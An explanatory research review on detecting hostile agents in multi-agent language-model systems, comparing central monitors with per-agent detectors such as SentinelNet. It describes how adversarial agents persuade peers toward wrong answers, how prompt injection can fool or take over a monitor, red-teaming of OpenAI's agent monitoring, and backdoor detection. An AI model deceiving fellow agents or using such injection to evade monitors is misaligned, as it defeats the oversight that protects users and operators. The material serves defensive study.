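# Detecting hostile agents without a central monitor in multi-agent collaboration

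## Agents that work together and the damage one hostile member can do

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model that receives a task, writes text, and often uses tools such as a web search or a code interpreter. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and read each other's output. Developers build these systems because some tasks are too large for one agent, or because they hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes. But reading each other's output can also lead agents into error, and one member may be working against the rest. Researchers disagree about where the defence belongs. Some put a detector inside every agent, some prefer one monitor with a view of the whole network, and others rely on signed records that an auditor can check later.

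### How a group reaches an answer

In the simplest group, each agent answers alone and a vote picks the result. In a debate, the agents also exchange messages. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard form of debate, in which three copies of one model first answer a question independently. In each later round, every agent receives the question, its own last response and the others' responses, and then answers again. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) describes the process with two functions. Agent *i* produces its next message as *f*ᵢ(*H*, *q*), where *q* is the question and *H* is the dialogue so far. After the last round, an aggregator function Φ turns all the agents' final messages into one answer. Φ may be a majority vote or another model that acts as judge.

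Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, describe a form of delegation in which a planner splits a task, hands the parts to specialist agents and sends their results to a verifier. A coordinator like this can stop errors from spreading. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, estimated that agents working in isolation amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator that checked work before passing it on. However, those errors were ordinary mistakes, and the coordinator was honest.

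Debate helps only a little even when all the agents are well-meaning. Batra and colleagues compared it with a plain vote on the agents' first answers and found a gain of about one percentage point in two of three models and an inconclusive gain in the third. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with debate than when agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

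### Hostile members and merely bad ones

An adversarial agent works against the shared task, either by design or because someone has compromised it. A faulty agent follows the rules but gives poor answers through error or weakness. The older distributed computing term "Byzantine agent" covers both, since it means any member that may behave arbitrarily. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* and add that the other agents cannot tell the two apart. In either case, the other agents receive a wrong answer with an argument for it.

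A misinformed agent can do a good deal of harm without bad intent, and a hostile agent can do the same harm on purpose. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave one of three debating agents a false but relevant passage. On questions of moral judgement, debate then scored 7 to 12 points below a plain vote among three non-communicating agents, one of which had read the same passage. The misled agent was outnumbered in the vote, but in debate it won peers over. It did so because it disagreed more often than other agents did. A peer that disagreed with it was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. The others adopted its answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17 percent when it spoke first.

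Detection produces a verdict on an agent or its message, often as a credibility score, a number expressing how far to believe it. Mitigation is what the group does in response. An agent may filter a message that scores badly, which means ignoring it, or the group may exclude the sender and ignore its later messages as well. Xie and colleagues also tried a gentler response, prompting the suspect to return to its assigned role. A correct verdict can come too late to help. Becker and colleagues added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, and it never raised accuracy because the agents had already settled on their answers.

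### Eight agents and one question

Suppose eight agents answer a multiple-choice question. Five are honest and three are hostile, as in Feng and Pan's tests. Every agent reads what the others write, and the option with the most votes wins. The right answer is B, and the hostile agents have settled on C.

In round one, the five honest agents choose B and the three hostile agents choose C, so B would win a vote at this point. Before round two, each honest agent reads four arguments for B and three for C. If one honest agent then switches to C, the vote is tied at four all. If two switch, C wins by five to three, even though the hostile agents are still a minority of the group.

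How likely is that? If each honest agent switches with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the five do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴.

That comes to about 8 percent when *p* is 0.1, 37 percent when it is 0.25 and 81 percent when it is 0.5. These figures are rough because copies of one model reading the same argument may well switch together. The risk is higher if one honest agent picks C by mistake in round one, because the group then starts from a tie and one agent switching is enough to decide the question.

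Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models often switched from a correct to an incorrect answer after reading their peers' responses, and that accuracy could fall even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. An agent's stated reason for switching doesn't prove that it checked anything. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4 percent of the eventual changes of answer had already happened at that point, compared with 22.3 percent among agents that reconsidered alone.

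A correct majority offers some protection. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended on the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. Weaker models that faced a wrong majority tended to defer to it. The five honest agents therefore start with majority pressure on their side, but after two of them defect, that pressure favors C, and further rounds are more likely to reinforce the error than to correct it.

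A detector's false positive rate is the share of honest agents that it flags as hostile, and its false negative rate is the share of hostile agents that it passes as honest. If a detector flags one of the group's five honest agents and two of its three hostile ones, its false positive rate is 20 percent and its false negative rate is 33 percent. A faulty agent counts as honest in this calculation, so flagging it is a false positive however bad its answer was.

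If the group excludes all three flagged agents, four honest members face one hostile one. That is a better position than five against three, but two converts would still give C the majority. If the detector had not flagged the honest agent, the count would be five to one, and two converts would only produce a tie. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. The detector classified six of eight agents correctly, or 75 percent, while one that never flags any agent would score 62.5 percent on this group without stopping any of the hostile ones.

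### Who can send messages to whom

So far, every agent has read every other agent's messages. A group's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom, and it affects how far one bad message travels. The table applies four basic topologies to the eight agents. Its last column follows *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026), which tested versions with five agents.

| Topology | Who reads whom | Links among eight agents | Who decides |
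|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every agent reads all the others | 28 | Majority vote |
| Sparse | Each agent reads a few neighbours, say three | 12 | Majority vote |
| Star | One central agent exchanges messages with the rest | 7 | The central agent |
| Chain | Each agent reads only the one before it | 7 | The last agent |

Chataigner and colleagues replaced chosen agents' answers with a prejudiced one and counted how many later decisions changed. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a patient would return to hospital. With the model Qwen3-8B, corrupting the central agent in a star network changed about 27 percent of the outer agents' decisions. Corrupting up to three outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent's final answer. In a chain, corrupting the first agent's answer changed about a quarter of the second agent's decisions. In the complete and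 sparse networks, decisions changed little until four of the five agents were corrupted. However, each corrupted agent behaved normally again after one message, whereas a real adversary would keep sending corrupted answers.

Studies seem to disagree about how resilient hierarchies are. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which used the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, faulty members reduced a hierarchy's performance by 5.5 percent, a flat group's by 10.5 percent and a linear group's by 23.7 percent. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. With damaged messages, flat systems still completed 53.0 percent of tasks, while hierarchies completed 3.2 percent. Differences in how information reached the agents mostly explain the conflict. The leader of the earlier hierarchy saw several agents' attempts at the same subtask, so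 one bad version stood out. In the later study, the evidence had only one path through the hierarchy but a second path through the flat system. A second, undamaged route for information seems to protect a group, whatever its structure is called.

In a sparse network, an honest agent may read only hostile agents even when most of the group is honest. If each of the eight agents reads only three others, those three may happen to be the three adversaries, and the honest agent then sees a unanimous wrong answer.

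### Where a detector can sit

A central monitor is a single component that judges the agents for the whole group. In the example, it would read all eight messages and draw up one list of suspects for everyone. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues for dedicated monitoring agents on the grounds that an ordinary participant sees only its own part of the conversation and so misses coordinated manipulation. The usual objection is that a central monitor is a single point of failure, meaning that the group loses its protection if the monitor fails.

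A peer detector is a check that one agent runs on the messages it receives, so five honest agents might produce five different lists of suspects. Detectors run by the three hostile agents are worthless, since those agents can ignore them. Peer detectors also filter only what the honest agents read, and the aggregator may still count all eight votes. In the example this does no harm, because the five honest agents ignore the arguments for C and outvote the three hostile ones. But if two of the five were wrong from the start, the group would reach the wrong answer even with perfect message filtering.

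The remaining option is to audit the recorded messages after the task. An audit comes too late to correct the answer to the current question, but it can still establish who misled whom, and the group can use that before the next question. Feng and Pan also distinguish runtime defences from post-incident ones, and criticise the latter for acting only after the damage is done.

### What one malicious model costs

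Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, measured the damage across a wide range of systems. They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, each on a different field, and added a sixth, malicious model that gave wrong, misleading or unsafe answers. They made the sixth model malicious in four ways: by instructions in the prompt, by altering its internal activations, by training on bad answers, and by reinforcement learning with the reward reversed. They tested the systems on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following.

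The team tested eight collaboration methods. Routers send each question to one suitable model. Text methods let the models read each other's responses. Other methods combine the models' numerical predictions for the next word, or merge their trained parameters into a single model. The table gives the average loss for seven of the eight methods under the most damaging kind of malicious model.

| System | How the models combine | Largest average loss |
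|---|---|---|
| Graph router | A graph network picks one model per question | 34.99% |
| LLM router | A language model picks one model per question | 21.72% |
| DARE TIES | Merges the models' parameters | 8.10% |
| Text feedback | Models revise after criticism from others | 7.08% |
| Text debate | Models revise after reading others' answers | 4.79% |
| Logit average | Averages predictions for the next word | None observed |
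| Greedy soup | Merges only models that improve the result | None observed |

These losses are percentages of the same system's score without the malicious model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the graph router's raw score fell from 0.738 to 0.260 when the sixth model had altered activations. Debate went from 0.653 to 0.659 under the same attack. This is probably because when a router picks the malicious model, no other model can challenge its answer.

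Debate's score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 0.871 to between 0.743 and 0.779, depending on the kind of malicious model. But some of its scores rose after the malicious model joined, including one on an instruction-following test, which went from 0.438 to as much as 0.614. Because scores moved so much in both directions, the average loss of under five percent is a rough estimate. It also applies to groups with one hostile member in six, a milder case than three in eight. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of malicious models to five in tests of the graph router and debate, performance fell by 88.0 percent on a safety test and by 58.9 percent on GSM8K.

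They also tried two sorts of defence. In one, an outside judge scored every model's first answer and disabled the lowest scorers. The other used no outsider. The outside judge performed 4.5 percent better on average, but this is limited evidence for central monitoring because much of the gap comes from the routers, where the defence without an outsider hardly involved peer checking. The LLM router, for instance, picked at random between its two top-ranked models. In debate, where the models voted on which members to exclude, the two approaches performed almost equally. Against the model with altered activations, the peer vote scored 0.365 on the safety test and 0.664 on GSM8K, and an outside judge built on the same base model matched both figures.

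## The argument that one central monitor is a single point of failure

In Yang and colleagues' debates, an outside judge protected the agents about as well as a peer vote did, but both were working as intended. The usual argument for putting detectors inside the agents is about what happens when a central monitor fails. Feng and Pan write that defences acting during a task often rely on centralised designs, "creating single points of failure, scalability limits, and high computational overhead". Their own system, SentinelNet, gives every agent a detector instead. They took the idea from federated learning, in which many machines train a model together without pooling their data, and from blockchains, whose participants agree on a shared record without a central authority.

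Other researchers describe coordinators in nearly the same words. Xie and colleagues write that a coordinator "simplifies control but creates a single point of failure". *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls central coordination a bottleneck and "a catastrophic single point of failure". But a coordinator assigns the work and assembles the answer, whereas a monitor only judges, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

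Applied to monitors, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The whole group's protection depends on the verdicts of one central monitor.
2. That monitor can fail, by accident or because someone attacks it.
3. When it fails, no other component takes over its work.
4. So a single failure can leave every agent unprotected.
5. Detectors inside separate agents are unlikely to fail all at once.
6. So the group is safer with a detector in every agent.

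The first four steps hold for a group with one monitor and no backup. But the third depends on the group's design, since an operator can run a second monitor on another machine. The conclusion rests mostly on step 5, which is doubtful when every agent runs a copy of the same detector, because a message that gets past one copy will probably get past the rest. The conclusion also assumes that peer detectors are nearly as accurate as the central monitor. If they miss many more attacks in normal operation, the group may do better with the central monitor, even though it occasionally fails.

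Distributing the detectors also leaves the aggregator as a single point of failure. If an attacker takes over a judge model that picks the final answer, the attacker can choose that answer even if every honest agent has an accurate detector.

### When the monitor stops

A safety component fails open if everything passes when it breaks, and fails closed if everything stops. In the earlier example of eight agents, five honest members choose B and three hostile ones argue for C. If their central monitor crashes after round one and fails open, the honest agents read all three arguments for C, just as they would with no monitor. Messages keep flowing, so the crash may go unnoticed.

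If the monitor fails closed, no further messages get through. In a debate this does little harm, because the agents can vote on their first answers, and B wins by five to three. But if a planner is waiting for specialists' results, the work stops. A hostile agent whose only goal is to disrupt the task can then succeed by crashing the monitor.

Spreading detection across agents helps with this kind of failure. If one honest agent's detector fails open, only that agent reads the arguments for C. At worst, it switches to C and the vote ties four to four, provided the other detectors also discard its arguments for C. If the detector fails closed, the agent ignores its peers and keeps its own first answer, which is B. Failing closed does more harm in a chain, where an agent that ignores the one before it discards all the work done up to that point.

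A detector can also fall between failing open and failing closed. In MeshHeal, agents rate one another's work, and the detector leaves an agent's status unchanged while it has fewer than three comparable ratings. An agent in good standing stays that way, as it would if the detector failed open, but an excluded agent stays excluded. A hostile newcomer would pass at first under such a rule, although MeshHeal's agents also review each piece of work before using it.

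### Overload and takeover

A central monitor for the eight agents reads eight messages per round. If every agent instead checks all the others, each one reads seven messages, almost as many as the central monitor, and the group makes 56 checks, seven times the monitor's total. If each agent checks only three neighbours, the group makes 24 checks. The load per agent then stays at three checks however large the group grows, whereas a central monitor has more messages to read with every new agent.

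So peer detectors relieve overload mainly in sparse networks. Sparse networks can work well. Chen and colleagues ran one with 576 agents and about five neighbours each, and it solved 81.4 percent of tasks, compared with 80.8 percent when all the agents could reach one another. A central component may have more to read than fits in a model's context. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents must find tools that other agents own, lists no score for a single registry of all the tools. The entry reads "out of context", apparently because the registry was too long for a model to read. An operator can divide a monitor's reading among several machines, but each machine then sees only part of the traffic.

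A monitor under an attacker's control is worse than a broken one because it can turn the group's defences against honest members. If it excludes three of the five honest agents, C wins by three to two without the hostile agents having to persuade anyone. They have an obvious way to reach the monitor, since it reads everything they write. If the monitor is a language model, they can hide instructions to it in an ordinary message, a technique known as prompt injection.

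Peer detectors read the same messages as a central monitor and face the same trick. An attacker has to fool more than one of them, but in this group fooling two is enough to give C the majority. The number of detectors an attacker must fool depends on the margin of the vote, so adding detectors without widening that margin may achieve little.

Central monitors in use have gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, reported several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using to monitor its own agents on and before 21 July 2026.

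The counterargument is that an operator can repair a central monitor in one place. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though METR had not evaluated that statement. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming as ways to evaluate and improve the monitoring system. With peer detectors, each correction has to reach every agent, and some owners may install it late or never.

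OpenAI's monitoring also has several layers, including probes of a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agents' behavior and an agent that investigates further. Human responders back up these layers. A central monitor therefore need not be a single component, and one layer may catch what another misses. However, layers that depend on the same data feed will all fail if that feed stops.

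### Blind spots

A monitor can run without interruption and still miss attacks it is bad at recognising. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) shows that whether more detectors help depends on what each can observe. Its attacks came from harmful requests rather than hostile agents. In some cases the central planner approved a request to write malicious code, but the agent that had to write it refused, stopping harm that the planner had missed.

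In other cases the planner gave each agent only a small, isolated instruction, so the agents could not tell what the overall task was. In 66.37 percent of cases, they completed the harmful task without any effective check. A peer detector that sees only fragments of the task would face the same difficulty.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues for a central monitor using a hypothetical group of 45 agents that pass requests around in circles. A single agent should be enough to resolve 85 percent of requests, and only 2 percent should need three agents. Instead, the first share has dropped to 67 percent, and 18 percent of requests are circulating among several agents. A monitor with records from all 45 could detect the loops by mapping which agents pass work to which, while a single agent would see only its own handovers. The figures are invented and the example concerns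 wasted effort, but hostile agents could similarly divide an attack into steps that each look harmless.

Spreading detection across several monitors can therefore catch attacks that one monitor would miss, as long as they don't all share the same weakness. But it can also miss attacks that a central monitor might catch, because some warning signs appear only across the whole group.

### Agents with different owners

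Sometimes no one has the right to run a central monitor. Laws and Lazou (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents with separate operators, models and memories. No single party can see the whole task or has the authority to make every agent behave. Personal agents may also hold data that their owners do not want to show to a central system. Feng and Pan similarly assume that a defender can read the messages agents exchange but cannot directly correct an agent's reasoning.

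The case for peer detectors is clearest when the agents have different owners, because each owner can check the messages their own agent receives without anyone's permission. Excluding an agent from the whole group is harder, since the owners have to agree. They could also appoint a shared monitor if they were all willing to let it read their messages.

This argument concerns authority, and it would hold even if central monitors never failed. Having no central authority does not make a group safe either. Laws and Lazou credit decentralisation with eliminating single points of failure, but in their tests one malicious agent could still cause up to 100 percent of tasks to fail. It could also raise the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by up to 7.7 times, and extract up to 94 percent of the relevant earlier tasks from honest agents. As a defence, they propose a verified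 record of every action, with an auditor to examine it.

### What happened when a manager failed

Chen and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of the argument. They compared MeshHeal with several other systems, including AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents. Six agents solved mathematics problems that each required two abilities, and no agent had both. The researchers set up AutoGen with a mandatory manager, agent A3, which delegated the work, received the results and wrote the final answer.

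The team degraded an agent by replacing its strong model, gpt-oss-120b, with the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B. The agent still responded normally but gave worse answers, so it was faulty rather than hostile. The table shows the proportion of correct answers over five successive stages of 126 problems, averaged over five runs. AgentNet and RAPS are decentralised systems that choose where to send work based on past results.

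| Stage | AutoGen | AgentNet | RAPS | MeshHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents healthy | 0.627 | 0.794 | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| A5, an ordinary agent, degraded | 0.659 | 0.579 | 0.492 | 0.778 |
| A5 and A3, AutoGen's manager, degraded | 0.183 | 0.452 | 0.405 | 0.770 |
| Only A3 degraded | 0.135 | 0.532 | 0.524 | 0.841 |
| Both restored | 0.770 | 0.563 | 0.524 | 0.857 |

AutoGen lost no accuracy when A5 became weak, but it fell from 0.659 to 0.183 when the manager became weak as well. The fourth stage shows that a weak manager alone was enough to cause the fall. Some of the change between stages comes from noise or differences in the questions, since AutoGen with healthy agents scored 0.627 at the start and 0.770 at the end, but a fall of 48 points is far too large to be explained that way. In a separate experiment on three sets of questions, weakening both agents lowered AutoGen's accuracy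 from 0.787 to 0.424.

However, this tests a coordinator rather than a monitor. Every path in the design ran through the manager, and a weak model then wrote every final answer. If a monitor only observes messages and lets them continue when it fails, its failure would leave the group no worse off than having no monitor. The result applies better to a monitor that every message must pass through, especially one that can alter or replace an answer.

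Chen and colleagues also made one of the two agents they were going to degrade the manager. A randomly chosen manager would have been one of those two only a third of the time. Their figures show how much damage a central failure can do, but not how likely one is. A hostile manager might do more damage than a weak one, because it could choose wrong answers that were hard to spot.

The other columns complicate the case against a centre. AgentNet and RAPS had no manager, yet they lost more than 20 points when A5 alone became weak, and they were slow to recover. AutoGen returned to 0.770 once its manager had the strong model back, while AgentNet reached only 0.563 and RAPS 0.524. Chen and colleagues point out that a system gets no new evidence about an agent once it stops sending that agent work, which may explain the difference. The difference also gives some support to the claim that central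 systems are easier to repair.

### Hubs in networks without a centre

A network can have critical members even if no member has been put in charge. In Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, an agent receives a task that requires particular tools, and each tool belongs to exactly one agent in the network. Agents can contact only their direct neighbours, so they have to pass requests along until they reach the right owner, and then send the results back.

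The adversarial agents in this test forwarded each request to the least promising neighbour, without lying or arguing. With no adversaries, the network completed 53.7 percent of tasks. One adversary cut that to 22.5 percent, two to 13.5 percent and three to 3.2 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues do not give the size of the network in this test. Their networks range from 10 to 1,000 agents, so three adversaries could be anywhere from 0.3 to 30 percent of the network.

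The damage was worst when adversaries were hubs or linked regions with different specialities, though there are no separate figures for those positions. Hubs arise in one of the benchmark's three types of network because new agents are more likely to connect to well-connected ones. In the 1,000-agent version, agents had about six links on average, while the most connected had 95. A hostile hub could misdirect other agents' requests, and it might also control tools they needed, because well-connected agents were more likely to own tools.

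None of these agents had a detector, so the test does not directly measure how well peer detection works, but it does show that removing the coordinator is not enough. The benchmark is also severe, because each tool has only one owner, which makes that owner a single point of failure for the tool. In MeshHeal, by contrast, three agents held each ability, and at least two of the three stayed healthy throughout.

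An agent monitoring its peers from the edge of a network may correctly identify a hostile hub, but this is of little use if the agent's only practical route to a tool runs through that hub. The agent must then either trust the hub with the request or give up on the task. Detection helps when the agent has another route to the tool or can turn to another agent that can do the same work.

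## The case for a detector in every agent: SentinelNet

Feng and Pan published SentinelNet in October 2025 and revised it in April 2026. It gives an agent a small trained model that scores every message the agent receives, so no component needs a view of the whole group. The agent ignores the senders of the worst-scoring messages and keeps debating with the rest.

Putting a detector in every agent has advantages beyond avoiding a single point of failure. A hostile agent in a debate does much of its damage when other agents read its messages, so the natural time to check a message is just before an honest agent reads it. A detector that looks only at final answers misses the persuasion that led to them. The design also suits groups with several owners, since each owner can install a detector independently.

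An agent that distrusts a peer stops reading that peer's messages, but the others can keep reading them, so one detector's mistake doesn't remove an honest member from the group. The scorer has only 3 billion parameters because Feng and Pan want it to run on devices with limited resources.

*SentinelNet* claims to present the first decentralised framework for proactively detecting and mitigating malicious behaviour in multi-agent collaboration. That is doubtful, because three months earlier *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) described DecentLLMs, a system in which agents score answers without a leader. Two months before that, *PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) had agents inspect each other's reasoning for signs of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give a particular output. A model with a backdoor tends to jump to its answer, so the reasoning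 and the answer don't match. In debates between two agents, PeerGuard caught roughly 75 to 96 percent of the triggered answers.

A hostile agent that argues coherently for a false answer would pass such a check. SentinelNet contributes a scorer trained on persuasive wrong arguments, combined with a lasting blacklist.

### Training on staged debates

Recordings of real attacks on groups of agents are scarce, so Feng and Pan made their own by running debates among five agents under three published attacks and saving every message. In the table, MMLU is a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat falsehoods, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

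| Attack | What the attacker does | Honest and hostile agents | Rounds | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration, or persuasive | Argues persuasively for a wrong answer | 3 and 2 | 5 | 1,000 from MMLU, 700 from TruthfulQA |
| NetSafe | Exploits the network's topology | 4 and 1 | 6 | Over 1,000 from CommonsenseQA, over 800 from GSM8K |
| Adversary-in-the-middle (AITM) | Inserts misleading text into messages between agents | 3 and 2 | 3 | 1,000 from GSM8K, 560 from MMLU |

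From these five thousand or so questions they made more than 100,000 training pairs, about 20 per question. The prompt for the persuasive attack tells the hostile agent to build mutual trust and to stress its honesty and reliability while steering the others towards a wrong conclusion. (The paper's appendix prints this prompt under the judge's heading and the judge's prompt under the adversary's, evidently by mistake.)

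Each training example has four parts: a context containing the question and a summary of the debate so far, a chosen response that is a good answer, a rejected response that is misleading or wrong, and a reference containing a model answer with an explanation. In the one example that Feng and Pan print, a passage describes the dangers of lightning, and the agents must pick the false statement from four. The correct choice is the statement that swimming during a thunderstorm is a good idea. The rejected response picks the statement that lightning kills about one person a day in the United States, on the grounds that an average of one a day doesn't mean somebody dies every day.

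This is a poor argument, but an honest agent could easily have made it. Nothing in the text shows whether its author was hostile or just pedantic, and the training labels don't record intent. Feng and Pan label a debate 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and they choose the good and bad responses mainly by quality and accuracy. The scorer therefore learns to recognise wrong answers and bad arguments rather than hostile intent. It treats a faulty agent's mistake like an adversary's lie, and it would give a high score to an adversary that answers correctly for a while to gain trust.

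This may be what the group needs for the current question, but it fits less well with a permanent blacklist, which is a heavy penalty for one honest mistake.

The scorer could also have learned two shortcuts from the training debates. Honest agents were always in the majority and the context includes the other agents' answers, so a scorer could do fairly well by favoring the majority answer. It could also rely on writing style. Feng and Pan ran their debaters on Qwen2.5-72B and their adversaries on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger and newer model, although their threat model gives both sides the same capability. If the training debates used the same pairing, the scorer may have learned partly to distinguish the two models' prose. A test with honest and hostile agents on the same model would settle this, but they don't report one.

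### The two loss terms

Feng and Pan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into a reward model, which gives a text a numerical score for quality. Reward models are best known for their use in training chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers commonly train them on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and Feng and Pan trained SentinelNet's scorer the same way.

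Let *R*(*r*, *c*) be the score of response *r* in context *c*. The first loss term is

*L*_rank = −E[log σ(*R*(chosen, *c*) − *R*(rejected, *c*))].

Here E is the average over training examples, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If they score the same, it is 0.69, and if the chosen response scores 2 points below, it is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

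The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score in a debate would leave it unchanged. A score of −0.6 therefore has meaning only when compared with the scores of other messages in the same debate. This helps explain why SentinelNet ranks agents instead of setting a pass mark, a choice that causes problems later.

The second term compares the chosen response with the reference:

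*L*_align = −E[log σ(*R*(chosen, *c*) − *R*(reference, *c*))].

The total loss is *L* = *L*_rank + α*L*_align, where α sets the weight of the second term. Feng and Pan say this term aligns good answers with factual standards and keeps persuasive but false arguments from misleading the scorer.

The formula instead rewards the scorer for rating an agent's chosen answer above the reference. The loss is 0.69 when the two score the same and drops to 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher. This puts the reference in the same role as the rejected response. A term that held the two scores together would penalise a gap in either direction, for instance by squaring the difference.

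How much harm does this do? Possibly not much, because no reference answers turn up in a live debate. The scorer can also satisfy the term by learning a difference in format, since the agents' responses open with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and the printed reference does not. But in that case the term adds no factual anchor, and the protection against persuasive falsehoods comes from the first term alone. Feng and Pan neither state the value of α nor report a version trained without the second term. (An α of 128 does appear in their appendix, but it belongs to LoRA, the method they used to fine-tune the model by training a small set of added parameters.)

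### One round with eight agents

Feng and Pan call a protected agent a sentinel. Their abstract puts a detector in each agent, while the description of the method allows for installing it in selected ones. Algorithm 1, their formal listing of the procedure, has a sentinel do the following in every round:

1. Score each message in the light of the question and the summary of earlier rounds.
2. Rank the senders from the lowest score to the highest.
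3. Add the *k* lowest senders to a blacklist and keep them there for the rest of the debate.
4. Discard the messages of everyone on the blacklist.
5. Summarise the remaining messages and add the summary to the context.
6. Write the next answer from that context and the remaining messages.

The loop ends when the agents agree or the rounds run out.

In the earlier group of eight, agents 1 to 5 are honest and choose B, and agents 6 to 8 are hostile and argue for C. Agent 1 scores the other seven, with *k* set to 3. The scores in this example are invented.

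| Sender | Kind of agent | Answer | Score | What agent 1 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 6 | Hostile | C | −1.2 | Blacklists it |
| Agent 7 | Hostile | C | −0.8 | Blacklists it |
| Agent 5 | Honest | B | −0.6 | Blacklists it |
| Agent 8 | Hostile | C | 0.3 | Reads it |
| Agent 4 | Honest | B | 0.9 | Reads it |
| Agent 3 | Honest | B | 1.4 | Reads it |
| Agent 2 | Honest | B | 2.1 | Reads it |

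The filter wrongly dropped agent 5, which reached the right answer through muddled reasoning, and wrongly kept agent 8, which argued well for the wrong one. Agent 1 is still better off, because it now reads three arguments for B and one for C instead of four for B and three for C.

Suppose in round two agent 8 writes a weaker message and joins agents 6 and 7 at the bottom. Agent 1 adds agent 8 to the blacklist, which now holds all three hostile agents. Agent 5 is also still on the list, because Algorithm 1 has no step for removing an agent.

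Agent 8's first argument also stays in the context, because Agent 1 included it in the summary of round one and the algorithm keeps all earlier summaries. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warn that cutting off a source doesn't undo effects that have already spread. A sentinel could remove the argument by rewriting its old summaries whenever it blacklists an agent. It would be harder to win back an honest agent that had already adopted C and started arguing for it. That agent's messages would score badly, and the sentinel might blacklist it too.

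### How many to exclude, and how soon

Feng and Pan never give the value of *k*, although everything in the loop depends on it. In the example, a *k* of 2 would have removed two hostile agents and no honest ones in round one, and a *k* of 4 would have removed all three hostile agents and agent 5, which is honest.

A sentinel with *k* set to 3 excludes the three lowest-ranked agents in the first round even when every member of the group is honest, because the procedure has no outcome in which nobody is suspicious. Feng and Pan's detection tests all included three hostile agents among eight, so they don't show how the system behaves when there are none, which is presumably the usual case for most groups.

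The reported error rates give a clue to the missing value of *k*. False positive rates were 8 to 13 percent and false negative rates were 9 to 14 percent, so with five honest and three hostile agents, the detectors flagged between 3.0 and 3.4 agents per group on average. That is about what one would expect if *k* was 3, the true number of hostile agents, though other settings could produce a similar total. If *k* was 3, the tests gave the defence the number of hostile agents, which a real defender seldom knows.

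In Algorithm 1, a single low ranking is enough to blacklist an agent for the rest of the debate.

A rule that waited for a second low ranking would exclude far fewer honest agents. If an honest agent lands among the lowest *k* by bad luck in 10 percent of rounds, independently each time, the one-strike rule has a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of excluding it over three rounds. The two-strike rule lowers that chance to under 3 percent. For a hostile agent that ranks low in 80 percent of rounds, the chance of exclusion over three rounds falls only from 99 to 90 percent. The two-strike rule can't exclude anyone before round two, but a sentinel could still discard the worst messages in round one without blacklisting their senders.

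Under Algorithm 1, a blacklist can grow but never shrink, so as a debate goes on, the false negative rate can never rise and the false positive rate can never fall. Reporting both rates for each round would show the best round to stop, but Feng and Pan give one figure for each dataset.

### Accuracy over three rounds

Feng and Pan tested with eight agents, five honest and three hostile, a harder ratio than in the training debates. They added two datasets and three attacks that the scorer had not trained on. The datasets were MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and Scalr. The attacks were prompt injection, which plants instructions in an agent's input; PsySafe, which exploits biases such as overconfidence; and AutoInject, which adapts its misleading content to the other agents' replies. The table shows the accuracy of the group's majority vote.

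| Attacks | Gain from round one to round three | Accuracy in round three |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, NetSafe and AITM, all used in training | 16 to 24 points | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Prompt injection, PsySafe and AutoInject, none used in training | 9 to 14 points | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| No attack | Not given | 0.97 to 0.98 |

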